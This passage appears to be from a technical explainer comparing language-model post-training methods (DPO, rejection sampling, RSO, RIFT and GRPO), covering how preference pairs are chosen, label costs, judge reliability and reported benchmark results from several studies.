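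Xiao and colleagues suspect that extreme pairs lead to overfitting, since pairing the highest- and lowest-scoring completions gave the lowest training loss but not the best policy. The lowest-scoring of 200 completions may be so obviously broken that the policy learns little from avoiding it. Their recipe pairs the highest-scoring of all n completions with the lowest-scoring of a random five. They use the latter to approximate a score two standard deviations below the mean, although the lowest of five normally distributed scores averages only 1.2 below. The exact position probably matters less than avoiding both extremes. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* also finds that the quality of the chosen completion matters most, and cites experiments in which a random rejected completion worked about as well as the worst one.

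When a checker scores the completions, the developer pairs correct ones with incorrect ones. In *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization*, Pang, Yuan and colleagues (2024) drew 30 solutions to each GSM8K training problem from the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model and formed ten pairs per problem, or 55,000 to 60,000 in total. They added the human solution to the correct set in case the model produced no correct solution, and dropped problems with no incorrect solution. In later rounds they raised the sampling temperature from 0.8 to 1.3, hoping to get enough incorrect solutions.

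Easy prompts therefore cause a problem for DPO that they don't cause for rejection sampling. At a pass rate of 90 per cent, four draws almost always include a correct completion, but they include both a correct and an incorrect one only 34 per cent of the time.

### Sampling the pairs from a better policy

DPO can train on a public dataset of human comparisons, but the completions in it usually come from other models. Liu and colleagues argue that a proper estimate of the best policy requires pairs drawn from that policy. Their method, statistical rejection sampling optimisation (RSO), approximates this in four steps:

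1. Train a preference reward model on the human comparisons.
2. Draw 64 completions per prompt from the SFT model.
3. Keep eight of them, accepting each with probability e^((score − highest remaining score)/β).
4. Pair up the eight, let the reward model pick the winner of each pair, and train the policy with DPO's loss or a similar one.

Liu and colleagues tested β at 0, 0.05, 0.5 and 5, and 0.5 worked best.

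They compared RSO with other methods on summaries of Reddit posts and on assistant replies. All policies started from the same SFT model with 770 million parameters. The table gives the share of comparisons in which PaLM 2-L, a larger language model, preferred the policy's text to the dataset's reference text.

| Training | Summaries | Assistant replies |
|---|---|---|
| SFT on the highest-scoring completion (RAFT) | 53.8% | 25.0% |
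| SFT on completions above a score threshold (ReST) | 34.4% | 15.6% |
| DPO on the human comparisons | 67.7% | 24.0% |
| DPO on pairs from the SFT model | 69.0% | 39.6% |
| RSO | 71.9% | 41.0% |

For assistant replies, nearly all of the gain over ordinary DPO comes from using fresh completions labelled by the reward model. The rejection step adds only 1.4 points for replies and 2.9 points for summaries. Human raters favoured the rejection step more strongly. When choosing among the last three methods in the table, they preferred RSO's summary 48 per cent of the time, against 21 per cent for DPO on human comparisons and 10 per cent for DPO on pairs from the SFT model. For assistant replies, the shares were 31, 15 and 22 per cent respectively. On summaries, the raters ranked the two DPO methods in the opposite order to PaLM 2-L, which is a reason not to trust small differences in the table.

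RSO's advantage also depends on the policy. With an 11-billion-parameter policy, RSO led DPO in human comparisons by one point on summaries and 17 points on assistant replies.

### Fine-tuning on the winners or training on pairs

Liu and colleagues' experiment includes a fairly direct test of whether rejected completions are worth using. It compared RAFT with DPO trained on pairs from the SFT model. Both methods used completions from the same model and the same reward model, but DPO did about 15 points better on both tasks. Rafailov and colleagues found a similar gap on Reddit summaries. SFT on the chosen summaries hardly improved the model, while GPT-4 preferred DPO's summaries to human-written ones about 61 per cent of the time.

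The result is different with correctness labels. Pang and colleagues trained the same model on the same pairs in several ways and measured accuracy on GSM8K after one round.

| Training | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 55.6% |
| SFT on the correct completions | 65.2% |
| DPO on the pairs | 61.8% |
| SFT on the correct completions, then DPO | 60.3% |
| DPO plus a likelihood term | 73.1% |

Plain DPO did worse than SFT. The log-probability of the correct completions fell during DPO training, which the loss permits. SFT raised the probability of the incorrect completions almost as much as that of the correct ones, presumably because they share much of their wording.

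The method in the last row adds a length-normalized SFT loss on the chosen completion to DPO's loss. This makes the correct completions more likely and the incorrect ones less likely. Doubling the data raised SFT's accuracy only to 66.9 per cent, so a shortage of examples does not explain the gap. Three more rounds with the combined loss brought accuracy to 81.6 per cent, with the last round adding only half a point.

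*A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning* (Xiong, Yao and colleagues, 2025) also found that rejection sampling outperformed plain DPO. On a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model, the rejection sampling method, RAFT, averaged 52.3 per cent across three tests, compared with 48.8 per cent for DPO with repeated rounds. This comparison is weaker because each method drew its own completions and DPO ran on different software. Nearly all of the gap also comes from Minerva Math, where RAFT scored 40.8 per cent and DPO 31.2 per cent.

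Developers can also use the methods in sequence. *Distillation, Self-Training, and the Fragility of Learned Chemical Reasoning* (2026) compares rejection sampling followed by DPO with DPO alone on chemistry problems. An 8-billion-parameter model rose from 31.0 per cent to 42.8 per cent with both stages, but only to 37.1 per cent with DPO alone. The number of pairs was nearly the same, so a shortage of pairs does not explain the difference. Neither recipe changed the results of a 27-billion-parameter model much. It started at 79.0 per cent and ended at 79.6 per cent with both stages and 78.8 per cent with DPO alone.

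DPO may mainly make a model more consistent on problems it can already solve. *Sequent-Prover* (2026) compares SFT and DPO checkpoints of models trained to write logical reasoning that a program can check. At 4 billion parameters, both checkpoints solved the same 7,213 problems at least once. DPO solved another 25 and SFT another 8. The DPO checkpoint solved problems more reliably across attempts, and more of its reasoning passed the check.

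If a checker is available, plain DPO is a poor substitute for rejection sampling. DPO with a likelihood term is a better choice, and it uses the wrong completions that rejection sampling throws away.

### What the labels cost

Human comparisons take the most work. The Reddit dataset that Liu and colleagues used has 93,000 of them, and the assistant dataset has 161,000 for training. If each comparison takes two minutes, the smaller dataset takes 3,100 hours to read. A developer collects the comparisons once and can then use the reward model on any number of completions, until the policy changes so much that the comparisons no longer represent its output.

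A language model can replace the annotators, but the number of judgments it has to write grows quickly. Here is the work needed to score eight completions for one prompt.

| Scorer | Preparation | Work per prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Checker | An answer key or tests | 8 answer checks |
| Preference reward model | Tens of thousands of comparisons | 8 readings, no text generated |
| Language model judge, every pair | Instructions for the judge | 28 judgments |
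| Language model judge, knockout tournament | Instructions for the judge | 7 judgments |

The tournament finds only the best completion, which is enough for rejection sampling. *Beyond Pipelines* (2025), a survey of AI agents, names low cost and high reliability as the main advantages of rewards based on the final answer. The cost is low only if someone has already written the answer key.

The methods also differ in how many models must be in memory during training. SFT on selected completions needs only the policy. DPO needs the policy and the reference model, although a developer can compute the reference model's log-probabilities in advance and then unload it. Liu and colleagues count four models for standard reinforcement learning from human feedback: the policy, the reference model, the reward model and a value model that predicts future reward. If each model has 7 billion parameters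 stored at two bytes each, the weights alone take 14 gigabytes for SFT, 28 for DPO and 56 for standard reinforcement learning from human feedback. Each model being updated needs several times more memory than its weights take. Rejection sampling and RSO run the reward model before training starts, so it takes up no memory during training.

### How far people and judges agree

Rafailov and colleagues had people compare summaries from different policies. Two people agreed on 87 per cent of the pairs when one policy was good and the other clearly worse, and on 65 per cent when both were good. Agreement by chance would be 50 per cent.

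If every pair has a better summary and people make independent mistakes, 65 per cent agreement means that each person is right about 77 per cent of the time. A majority of three would be right about 87 per cent of the time, but would require three times as many annotations. In practice, some pairs have no better summary, and no number of annotators can settle those. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, asked three annotators to judge each of 350 pieces of creative writing and discarded every case on which they disagreed. This left 207, so each usable example took about five annotations.

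Noisy labels like these limit what a reward model can learn. Liu and colleagues trained one that agreed with new human judgments 73 per cent of the time on summaries and 70 per cent on assistant replies.

Language model judges agree with people about as often as people agree with each other, but their mistakes are systematic. GPT-4 preferred longer and more repetitive summaries than people did. When Rafailov and colleagues asked it which summary was better, it chose DPO's in 47 per cent of comparisons with another policy. When they also asked which was more concise, it chose DPO's in 54 per cent, closer to the 58 per cent for people. Rejection sampling with a judge that prefers longer text would therefore select longer completions in every round. Developers can check for this by comparing the average length of kept and discarded completions. They can also have the judge compare each pair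 in both orders to cancel any preference for the completion shown first.

Two widely used benchmarks test whether a scorer picks the better of two completions. RM-Bench contains pairs with subtle differences and misleading style, and JudgeBench contains hard knowledge and reasoning questions. Wang and colleagues published these results in February 2026. The last two rows show judges they trained.

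| Scorer | RM-Bench, chat | RM-Bench, mathematics | RM-Bench, overall | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, prompted as a judge | 67.2 | 67.5 | 72.5 | 59.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528, prompted as a judge | 76.7 | 74.3 | 72.8 | 78.8 |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B, outputs one number | 71.8 | 59.2 | 70.5 | 65.0 |
| Principles-Qwen32B, trained judge | 80.4 | 92.0 | 86.2 | 81.4 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, trained on verdicts | 68.7 | 95.9 | 84.9 | 75.7 |
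| Qwen3-30B-A3B, trained on verdicts and reasons | 74.9 | 95.5 | 87.1 | 82.0 |

The prompted judges date from 2024 and 2025, so the best current models probably do better. In this table, trained judges that write out their reasoning score well above ordinary reward models, although Lambert's textbook ranks reasoning judges lower. The trained judges do best in mathematics, where a checker could often replace them, and worst in chat, where developers have no checker.

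Correctness labels are more reliable than preference comparisons, but they capture fewer aspects of a response's quality. A rule-based checker rarely accepts a wrong answer to a mathematics problem, but it does not measure how clearly the answer is explained.

### Right choices for the wrong reasons

High accuracy can also hide poor judgment. In a 2026 Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL) paper, Wang and colleagues tested 19 language models as judges on comparisons for which human experts had explained their choices. They split each explanation into separate reasons, had the judge list its five main reasons, and measured the share of human reasons the judge found. Each of the judge's reasons could match only one human reason, so a vague remark could not count several times.

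In one example, a user asked for advertisements of up to 100 characters for "Tips", a game to play in advance to relieve stress. The experts preferred response B. Response A left out the name, exceeded the limit and used hashtags, while B failed to mention playing in advance. Two OpenAI models, o3 and the smaller o3-mini, also chose B. o3 identified three of the experts' four reasons, but o3-mini identified none. Instead, o3-mini cited B's emoji and its heading, which gave the length as under 100 characters, without counting the characters.

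The two models had similar accuracy over the whole test, but o3-mini matched almost 50 per cent fewer of the human experts' reasons than the other model. Even the best models matched only about 40 per cent, partly because a judge gets no credit for a valid reason that the expert did not write down. The difference between models with similar accuracy is therefore more informative than the absolute match rate.

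Training a judge only on verdicts made its reasons worse. Their match with human reasons fell from 25 to 21 per cent, and the share that praised one response without comparing it with the other rose from 18 to 62 per cent. Wang and colleagues then multiplied the reward for a correct verdict by a score for matching the human reasons, so a correct verdict with entirely wrong reasons earned no reward. The match rose to 37 per cent. A policy trained with this judge scored 69.1 per cent on a creative writing test, compared with 62.0 per cent for one trained with the verdict-only judge.

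*Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) finds the same mismatch between verdicts and explanations far more often in comparisons than in mathematics. This is probably because a judge that guesses will pick the better of two completions half the time, while a wrong method rarely produces a correct answer such as 4,872. The trace errors that Uesato and colleagues measured show that wrong methods do sometimes reach correct answers in mathematics, especially with small numbers and simple problems.

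### Ranking completions that are all correct

A developer can also use both kinds of label, with a checker to remove wrong answers and preferences to rank the rest. Hiss, Dekoninck and Vechev (2026) tested this in *Learning from Saturated Data*, using 2,302 GSM8K problems that a small model, Qwen3-1.7B-Base, had solved in all eight attempts. They trained the model on those solutions in several ways and measured its accuracy on new GSM8K problems.

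| Training | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 67.8% |
| SFT on correct completions | 68.1% |
| DPO, pairs chosen at random | 67.7% |
| DPO, pairs judged by the model itself | 69.3% |
| DPO, pairs judged by Qwen3-30B | 75.5% |

Random pairs produced no gain, so the improvement must come from the stronger judge's preferences. The small model judged its own outputs poorly, and its rankings correlated slightly negatively with those of Qwen3-30B. The experiment does not show that DPO was necessary, because Hiss and colleagues did not try SFT on the responses the stronger judge ranked highest.

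Two further results limit the finding. On long sums, SFT reached 19.4 per cent, while DPO with the model's own judgments reached only 14.0 per cent. When the researchers started from an instruction-tuned version of the model, the stronger judge's pairs raised GSM8K accuracy only from 84.3 to 84.4 per cent. Much of the original gain may therefore have come from behaviours that ordinary post-training also teaches.

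### Written rubrics

Since 2025, researchers have increasingly used written rubrics for tasks without a single right answer. A rubric is a list of criteria for a prompt, often with weights. A judge decides whether a completion meets each criterion, and the score is the weighted share of criteria met. *Rubrics as Rewards* and *Reinforcement Learning with Rubric Anchors*, both from 2025, use such scores as rewards. Hiss and colleagues, who cite both papers, note that rubrics can be tedious to write.

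The experts' reasons in the advertisement example convert easily into a rubric. The weights here are invented.

| Criterion | Weight | Response A | Response B | Can a program check it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names the game | 3 | No | Yes | Yes |
| Stays under 100 characters | 3 | No | Yes | Yes |
| Mentions playing in advance | 2 | Yes | No | Not reliably |
| Has no hashtags | 1 | No | Yes | Yes |
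| Score | | 22% | 78% | |

Three of the four criteria need no judge. *Beyond Pipelines* describes similar rules for format and length used in training reasoning models. A program that counts characters would also have caught what o3-mini missed.

A rubric also scores responses against a fixed standard, so a developer can reject all of them. In a preference comparison, response B enters the training set because it beats A, even though B leaves out something the user asked for. If the developer marks the first three criteria as essential, both responses fail under the rubric, and the developer can draw more. Thresholds are still comparable across prompts only to the extent that the rubrics are, and one prompt may have much stricter criteria than another.

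Training on a rubric rewards only what the rubric includes, and this one doesn't require the advertisement to be persuasive. Errors also accumulate across criteria. If a judge is right about each criterion 95 per cent of the time, independently, it gets all four right only 81 per cent of the time. The best evidence that itemised criteria help is the improvement Wang and colleagues got from training on reasons, but this evidence is indirect because their judges gave reasons for each comparison instead of applying a list written in advance.

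A sensible procedure for rejection sampling is to use programs to check whatever they can, a judge to check the remaining essential criteria, and a preference reward model to choose among the completions that pass. The preference model is then used only for matters of taste, such as which advertisement is more persuasive, and only to compare completions for the same prompt, where its scores are meaningful.

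## Choosing between rejection sampling and reinforcement learning

A developer with a set of prompts and a checker can use rejection sampling, which fine-tunes the model on its own correct completions, or a reinforcement learning method such as GRPO. Both methods sample completions from the policy and score them with the same checker. Any difference in the results comes from how each method uses the scores and how often it samples new completions.

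### The two gradients

For one prompt, let gᵢ be the gradient of the log-probability of completion i, which is the direction that changes the weights to make this completion more likely. Let rᵢ be 1 if the completion is correct and 0 if it is wrong. Leaving out adjustments for length, the updates from n completions are

fine-tuning on correct completions: (1/n) Σ rᵢ gᵢ

GRPO: (1/n) Σ Aᵢ gᵢ, where Aᵢ = (rᵢ − m)/s.

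Here m and s are the mean and standard deviation of the n scores, and Aᵢ is the completion's advantage.

Suppose two of eight completions are correct. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), or 0.433. Each correct completion has an advantage of 0.75/0.433 = 1.73, and each wrong one has −0.25/0.433 = −0.58. Some software divides by n − 1 when it computes the standard deviation, which gives 1.62 and −0.54. Fine-tuning gives the two correct completions a weight of 1 each and ignores the other six.

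| Correct out of 8 | Fine-tuning: weight of each correct one | GRPO: weight of each correct one | GRPO: weight of each wrong one | Total weight on correct ones: fine-tuning, GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0 | 0, 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 2.65 | −0.38 | 1, 2.65 |
| 2 | 1 | 1.73 | −0.58 | 2, 3.46 |
| 4 | 1 | 1.00 | −1.00 | 4, 4.00 |
| 7 | 1 | 0.38 | −2.65 | 7, 2.65 |
| 8 | 1 | 0 | – | 8, 0 |

Fine-tuning on correct completions gives a prompt with seven of them seven times the weight of a prompt with one, which biases training towards easy prompts. GRPO gives the two prompts equal weight and learns nothing from a prompt whose completions are all correct or all wrong.

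The wrong completions change the average update less than the table suggests. A policy's probabilities add up to 1, so gᵢ averages zero over fresh draws from that policy. Subtracting the same number from every score therefore makes the update less noisy without changing its average direction. For a prompt with pass rate p, both methods then move the policy, on average, in the direction that raises p. Fine-tuning on the pooled correct completions gives this direction a weight of 1. GRPO with large groups gives it a weight of 1/√(p(1−p)), which is 4.6 at a pass rate of 5 per cent and 2 at 50 per cent.

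Rejection sampling can favour hard prompts even more strongly. If each prompt has equal weight in the training set, the factor is 1/p, where p is the pass rate, so it is 20 at a pass rate of 5 per cent. This version maximises the average log-probability of success. Tajwar, Zeng and colleagues (2026) observe in *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* that reinforcement learning does not maximise that quantity.

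All of this holds only for completions sampled from the current policy. After the first update, a fixed dataset comes from an older version of the policy, and further training keeps pulling the policy towards that version's correct answers. GRPO keeps sampling from the current policy, so its training data includes the mistakes that policy makes now. When it takes several steps on one batch, it multiplies each token's weight by the ratio of the token's new probability to its old one. It also clips this ratio, usually with a limit of 0.2, so a token in a correct completion stops contributing to the gradient once its probability is more than 20 per cent above the old value.

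### A close result with fresh samples

The comparison of RAFT with DPO in the previous section was part of a larger experiment. Xiong and colleagues trained two models on a set of about 860,000 mathematics problems. In each iteration, they drew four completions for each of 1,024 problems. They tuned every method separately. The table gives average accuracy on three mathematics tests, with 16 answers per question at a temperature of 1.

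| Method | Wrong completions it learns from | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | – | 23.6% | 13.1% |
| RAFT | None | 52.3% | 25.9% |
| RAFT++ | None | 56.1% | 27.6% |
| Reinforce | All | 53.9% | 24.2% |
| PPO | All | 52.5% | 26.9% |
| GRPO | Those for prompts with mixed results | 56.3% | 28.4% |
| Reinforce-Rej | Those for prompts with mixed results | 56.4% | 28.5% |

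RAFT++, which adds GRPO's probability ratios and clipping to rejection sampling, scored within a point of GRPO on both models. With the ratios but not the clipping, it did worse than plain RAFT. However, RAFT++ draws new completions from the current policy at every iteration, which is unusual for rejection sampling.

RAFT++ learned faster than GRPO at first, slowed at about iteration 100 and then fell behind. Its entropy, a measure of how varied the policy's output is, dropped much faster than GRPO's. Xiong and colleagues inferred that training only on successes narrows the policy until it stops finding new solutions. As evidence, they showed that raising the upper clipping limit from 0.2 to 0.28 kept the entropy steadier and improved RAFT++ late in training.

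Xiong and colleagues also examined why GRPO beats Reinforce, a basic method that in their setup gives every correct completion a weight of 1 and every wrong one −1. When all four completions sampled for a prompt are wrong, Reinforce makes each of them less likely without any example of what should replace them. Dropping these prompts improved Reinforce the most. Dropping prompts with only correct completions did little, and so did dividing the rewards by their standard deviation. They conclude that GRPO does better mainly because it discards prompts with only wrong completions.

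That conclusion concerns GRPO's lead over Reinforce. It cannot explain a lead over rejection sampling, which also never trains on prompts whose completions are all wrong. The explanation is also incomplete for Reinforce. Subtracting the mean score gives every completion in an all-wrong group a weight of zero, which should have the same effect as removing those prompts. But adding only this change to Reinforce did not increase reward, and it moved the model further from its starting point.

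### A large gap with 100 prompts

In October 2026, Chaudhry reported a much larger difference. The task was to apply a series of operations to a range of whole numbers. In one problem, the model must start with the numbers from 7 to 32, keep the multiples of 7, triple them, find each remainder modulo 7, subtract 9 and give the most frequent result, which is −9. Every answer is a single integer, so a program can check it exactly.

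Chaudhry trained Qwen3-4B-Base on three sets of prompts: 100 easy problems, 100 problems of mixed difficulty, and a "curated" set of 73 problems from the mixed set. The starting model had solved each of these 73 between one and seven times in eight attempts, so GRPO could learn from them. Rejection sampling drew 192 completions per prompt in a single round, kept all distinct correct ones and trained on them for several epochs. GRPO drew eight completions for each of eight prompts at each of 300 steps, so each method drew 19,200 completions on the 100-prompt sets.

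Chaudhry tried nine settings of rejection sampling for each prompt set, to avoid comparing GRPO with a badly tuned baseline, and ran GRPO with a published recipe and no tuning. The table gives accuracy on 300 new problems, averaged over three random seeds. The starting model scored 67.3 per cent.

| Training prompts | Rejection sampling | GRPO | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 65.9% | 74.3% | 8.4 |
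| Mixed | 69.6% | 78.8% | 9.2 |
| Curated | 66.9% | 77.8% | 10.9 |

On the 100 hardest test problems, GRPO scored between 41 and 58 per cent, while the starting model scored 29 per cent and rejection sampling reached at most about 30. Most of GRPO's gain on the mixed and curated sets came from these problems.

Chaudhry ran two controls to see whether GRPO's gain depended on correct scores. On new counting problems, GRPO scored 47.7 per cent with random rewards and 63.7 per cent with a reward for stating a final answer, right or wrong. Both results were below the starting model's, so the gain on these problems does depend on correct scores. The smaller gain on GSM8K may not, because GRPO rose from 88 to about 93 per cent with correct scores but reached 93.2 per cent with the reward for stating an answer.

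Length was another possible explanation, because GRPO's completions hit the 4,352-token limit more often and then counted as wrong. Even if every cut-off completion from rejection sampling had been right and every one from GRPO wrong, GRPO would still have led by 6.0 to 7.8 points. On a separate set of longer problems, the limit cut off 20 to 55 per cent of GRPO's completions, too many for a reliable comparison.

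Chaudhry predicted before training that choosing the right prompts would close most of rejection sampling's gap with GRPO, but it closed none of it. Rejection sampling scored 2.7 points lower with the curated prompts than with the full mixed set, though running the same model on a different machine could change a score by up to 2.3 points.

Fresher samples helped more. Chaudhry ran three rounds of rejection sampling on the curated prompts, each sampling from the model the previous round produced. Accuracy rose from 66.9 to 70.1 per cent, which closed about 30 per cent of the 10.9-point gap. This gain is close to the variation between machines, but the result was similar with eight answers per question at a temperature of 1. Those scores were 51.2 per cent after one round, 58.5 after three and 76.3 for GRPO, so three rounds closed 29 per cent of the gap. The agreement makes chance a less likely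 explanation. The three-round version also took about 18 per cent more training steps, which may explain part of the gain.

The remaining 70 per cent could have several causes, and the experiment does not separate them. GRPO learned from wrong completions and compared completions within a group. It also refreshed its samples 300 times instead of three, used a learning rate five times as high and drew more completions on the curated set.

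### Why the two studies disagree

The two studies' results most likely differ because they use "rejection sampling" to mean different things. Xiong and colleagues redrew completions at every iteration, while Chaudhry's main version drew them once from the starting model. Chaudhry did not test a version that redraws at every step, so the two results don't contradict each other.

The number of prompts may matter as much. With 860,000 problems, a policy rarely trains on the same one twice. Chaudhry's easy set gave 13,834 correct completions for only 100 problems, and in the selected setting the model trained on those completions eight times. Extra passes over the same solutions teach the model little about new problems. GRPO also reused the 100 prompts, but it trained on new solutions each time.

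Chaudhry's rejection sampling also had no limit on correct completions per prompt. A cap, or more draws for hard prompts, might have narrowed the gap, since GRPO's gain was largest on hard problems. GRPO made this adjustment automatically, because groups with eight identical scores had no effect on the weights. On the mixed prompts, the share of such groups rose from under 30 per cent at the start of training to between 61 and 70 per cent at the end.

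The starting models differ too. Qwen2.5-Math-7B more than doubled its score under every method that Xiong and colleagues tried. Part of such a gain can come from learning to finish with a readable answer, which any of the methods can teach, and a large gain shared by all the methods makes them look similar. In Chaudhry's study, one round of rejection sampling hardly improved on the starting model when the model always picked its most likely token, so nearly all of GRPO's gain was a lead over rejection sampling.

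Chaudhry tested one synthetic task on one model with 4 billion parameters, training small adapters instead of the full model, with three runs per method. The results show that drawing samples only once from the starting model can be a poor substitute for GRPO when prompts are scarce. The older study shows that redrawing frequently can close most of the gap when prompts are plentiful. Developers who see a gap should therefore first redraw more often and cap the easy prompts, which requires no new training software.

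### Learning from wrong completions without GRPO

A developer can also keep the single draw and add the wrong completions to the training loss. Simply multiplying each completion's log-probability by a score, positive for correct completions and negative for wrong ones, fails because a log-probability has no lower limit. Training can keep reducing the loss indefinitely by making wrong completions less likely, which damages other things the model has learned.

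Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *RIFT*, keep the logarithm for correct completions and replace it with the plain probability for wrong ones. The loss is

−r ln π(y) for a correct completion, with r = 1

−r π(y) for a wrong completion, with r = −0.2.

Suppose training lowers the probability of a wrong token from 0.1 to 0.001. The logarithmic version reduces the loss by 0.92, and another hundredfold drop in probability would reduce it by the same amount again. The linear version reduces the loss by only 0.02, and further drops would reduce it very little. The linear version only makes sense when applied to each token separately, because the probability of a whole completion with hundreds of tokens is so close to zero that the penalty would vanish.

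Liu and colleagues drew eight completions per problem, using either 3,000 problems from MATH or 4,000 from NuminaMath, a broader collection. The table shows average accuracy on seven mathematics tests.

| Model and training problems | Starting model | Rejection sampling | DPO | RIFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, MATH | 22.5% | 25.6% | 31.0% | 37.0% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, MATH | 29.0% | 45.8% | 40.7% | 48.7% |
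| Qwen3-1.7B, MATH | 29.5% | 42.4% | 41.6% | 44.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, NuminaMath | 22.5% | 35.9% | 35.8% | 37.7% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, NuminaMath | 29.0% | 45.4% | 46.7% | 48.8% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, NuminaMath | 29.5% | 39.0% | 41.6% | 42.9% |

RIFT beat rejection sampling in all six cases, by 11.4 points in the first and by 1.8 to 3.9 points in the others. The smaller figures are a better guide to what a developer can expect. Rejection sampling also used a learning rate five times RIFT's, which may have hurt its results. On a reasoning model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, rejection sampling lowered accuracy from 43.0 to 37.9 per cent, while RIFT raised it to 44.0. A drop that large after training on the model's own correct answers suggests the training was too aggressive. DPO was also at a disadvantage, because Liu and colleagues paired each completion with a human solution instead of pairing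 the model's correct completions with its wrong ones.

The size of the penalty hardly mattered. With scores of −0.2, −0.5 and −0.8 for wrong completions, the smallest model averaged 37.5, 36.8 and 37.2 per cent over three runs. Normalising the scores within each group, as GRPO does, gave 36.6 per cent. RIFT needed 20 gigabytes of memory on this model, compared with 18 for rejection sampling and 43 for DPO. Liu and colleagues did not run GRPO, so the experiment does not show how much of GRPO's lead RIFT would recover.

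Wrong completions may contribute more to training than their usual role suggests. Chaudhry cites a 2025 study in which training a model only to make wrong completions less likely often matched GRPO. In that study, training only on correct completions raised the success rate of a single attempt but lowered coverage over many attempts. The lower coverage is consistent with the rapid loss of variety in RAFT++.

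### Sharpening old abilities and adding new ones

A higher score can mean that a model solves new kinds of problems, or that it now reliably solves problems it used to solve occasionally. Researchers often try to tell these apart with pass@k, the share of problems solved at least once in k attempts, at a large k. With 64 attempts at each of 100 of Chaudhry's test problems, the starting model solved 98 per cent. After GRPO it solved between 95.7 and 96.7 per cent, and after single-round rejection sampling between 94.0 and 96.3 per cent. With eight attempts, it solved 7 to 12 percentage points more after GRPO than before.

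GRPO therefore mainly made the model more reliable here, but the test could show little else, because the starting model already solved 98 of the 100 problems and training could add only two. Some of those 98 may also have been lucky guesses at a small integer.

In *Select and Improve*, Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026) controlled what the model knew before reinforcement learning. They invented an arithmetic in which symbols such as "e7" stand for numbers in a scrambled order. Some problems asked for the result of a series of operations, and others gave the result and asked for the starting number. Working forward through the operations suits the first kind of problem, and working backward from the end suits the second.

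They fine-tuned copies of Qwen2.5-1.5B on forward solutions, backward solutions or a random mixture of both, using problems with two to five operations. They then ran GRPO and tested the models on problems with six to nine operations.

| Solutions in the SFT data | After SFT | After GRPO on 2 to 5 operations | After GRPO on 6 to 9 operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backward only | 24.5% | 18.4% | 50.8% |
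| Forward only | 57.0% | 48.0% | 58.3% |
| Both | 47.0% | 60.0% | 95.7% |

Within about 40 steps, the model trained on both methods learned to choose the suitable one for each problem. The other two models never learned the missing method. GRPO also made the models more accurate with the methods they had already learned, but only when the training problems were harder than those in the SFT data.

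Rejection sampling should be able to produce the same matching of method to problem, though Krishnamurthy and colleagues did not try it. After SFT, on the long problems that suit the forward method, the forward-only model solved 97.1 per cent and the backward-only model solved 11.9 per cent. If a mixed model chose between the methods at random and matched each model's accuracy, about 89 per cent of its correct completions on those problems would use the forward method. One round of fine-tuning on those completions would teach the model most of the preference.

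Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, varied how often a model succeeded before training. They rewarded models only for writing the exact words of one film quotation. Reinforcement learning raised one model's success rate from 3.5 to 99.9 per cent and another's from 0.48 to 10 per cent. A third model, which never wrote the quotation before training, learned nothing. After fine-tuning on the quotation raised the second model's starting rate to 14 per cent, reinforcement learning took it to 98.7 per cent.

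When the second model received partial credit based on how closely its text matched the quotation, it reached nearly 50 per cent without the extra fine-tuning. On a single competition problem, rewarding only the right answer raised another model's success rate from 3.9 to 10.2 per cent, whereas partial credit for useful steps raised it to 92.2 per cent.

Clay and colleagues take this as evidence that reinforcement learning can teach new behaviour if the reward is detailed enough, but their results support a more modest claim. Both models that learned to succeed through partial credit could already do so occasionally, and a success rate of 3.9 per cent gives a 92 per cent chance of at least one success in 64 attempts. A model that they had trained to avoid the competition problem's answer earned increasing partial credit but never reached the answer.

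These experiments used small models and fairly short training, so they don't establish a limit on what longer reinforcement learning can achieve. Krishnamurthy and colleagues cite work in which new abilities seem to emerge from prolonged training on hard problems. Neither GRPO with a right-or-wrong reward nor rejection sampling can reinforce a solution that the policy never generates. GRPO has a better chance of eventually reaching such solutions, because each improvement to the policy changes what it samples next.

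### Engineering, stability and reuse

Rejection sampling separates generation from training. A developer can generate completions on any available hardware, save and inspect them, and run ordinary SFT later. GRPO alternates between generation and training, so the software must load new weights into the sampling program after every update or every few updates, and a slow checker delays the whole run. GRPO does not need a value model, though, as PPO does.

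The compute comparison depends on how much tuning a developer does. For the mixed prompts, Chaudhry's three final rejection sampling runs took 7.0 GPU-hours of training, and the three GRPO runs took 27.1. Including the eight settings that were tried and discarded raises the rejection sampling total to 29.1 GPU-hours, close to GRPO's. The rejection sampling figures also leave out the compute for generating the initial completions. For the easy prompts, rejection sampling took 21.3 GPU-hours and GRPO took 15.5, because rejection sampling made eight passes over a larger set of correct completions.

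Tuning takes far less sampling when the data stay fixed. Chaudhry's nine trial runs for each prompt set reused the same completions. The same search with GRPO would have drawn 19,200 new completions per run, or more than half a million over all 27 runs. Developers can save completions from either method to train an ORM or a second model, or to include in a later dataset, but GRPO's completions lose most of their value for GRPO training after a few updates.

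Reinforcement learning is also more sensitive to its settings. Krishnamurthy and colleagues varied the learning rate for SFT by a factor of five, and the lowest loss on new examples changed by less than 1 per cent. When they raised GRPO's learning rate by the same factor, the success rate of the model trained with both methods fell from 97 to 54 per cent. Doubling the penalty on KL divergence fixed this with groups of eight completions but not with groups of sixteen.

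SFT can fail too, though the cause is usually easier to find. In Chaudhry's first attempt, the loss left out the token that ends a completion, so the models weren't trained to end their answers, and up to 36 per cent of the answers ran into the length limit. Chaudhry saw this in the validation results, corrected the loss and restarted the runs with the same data.

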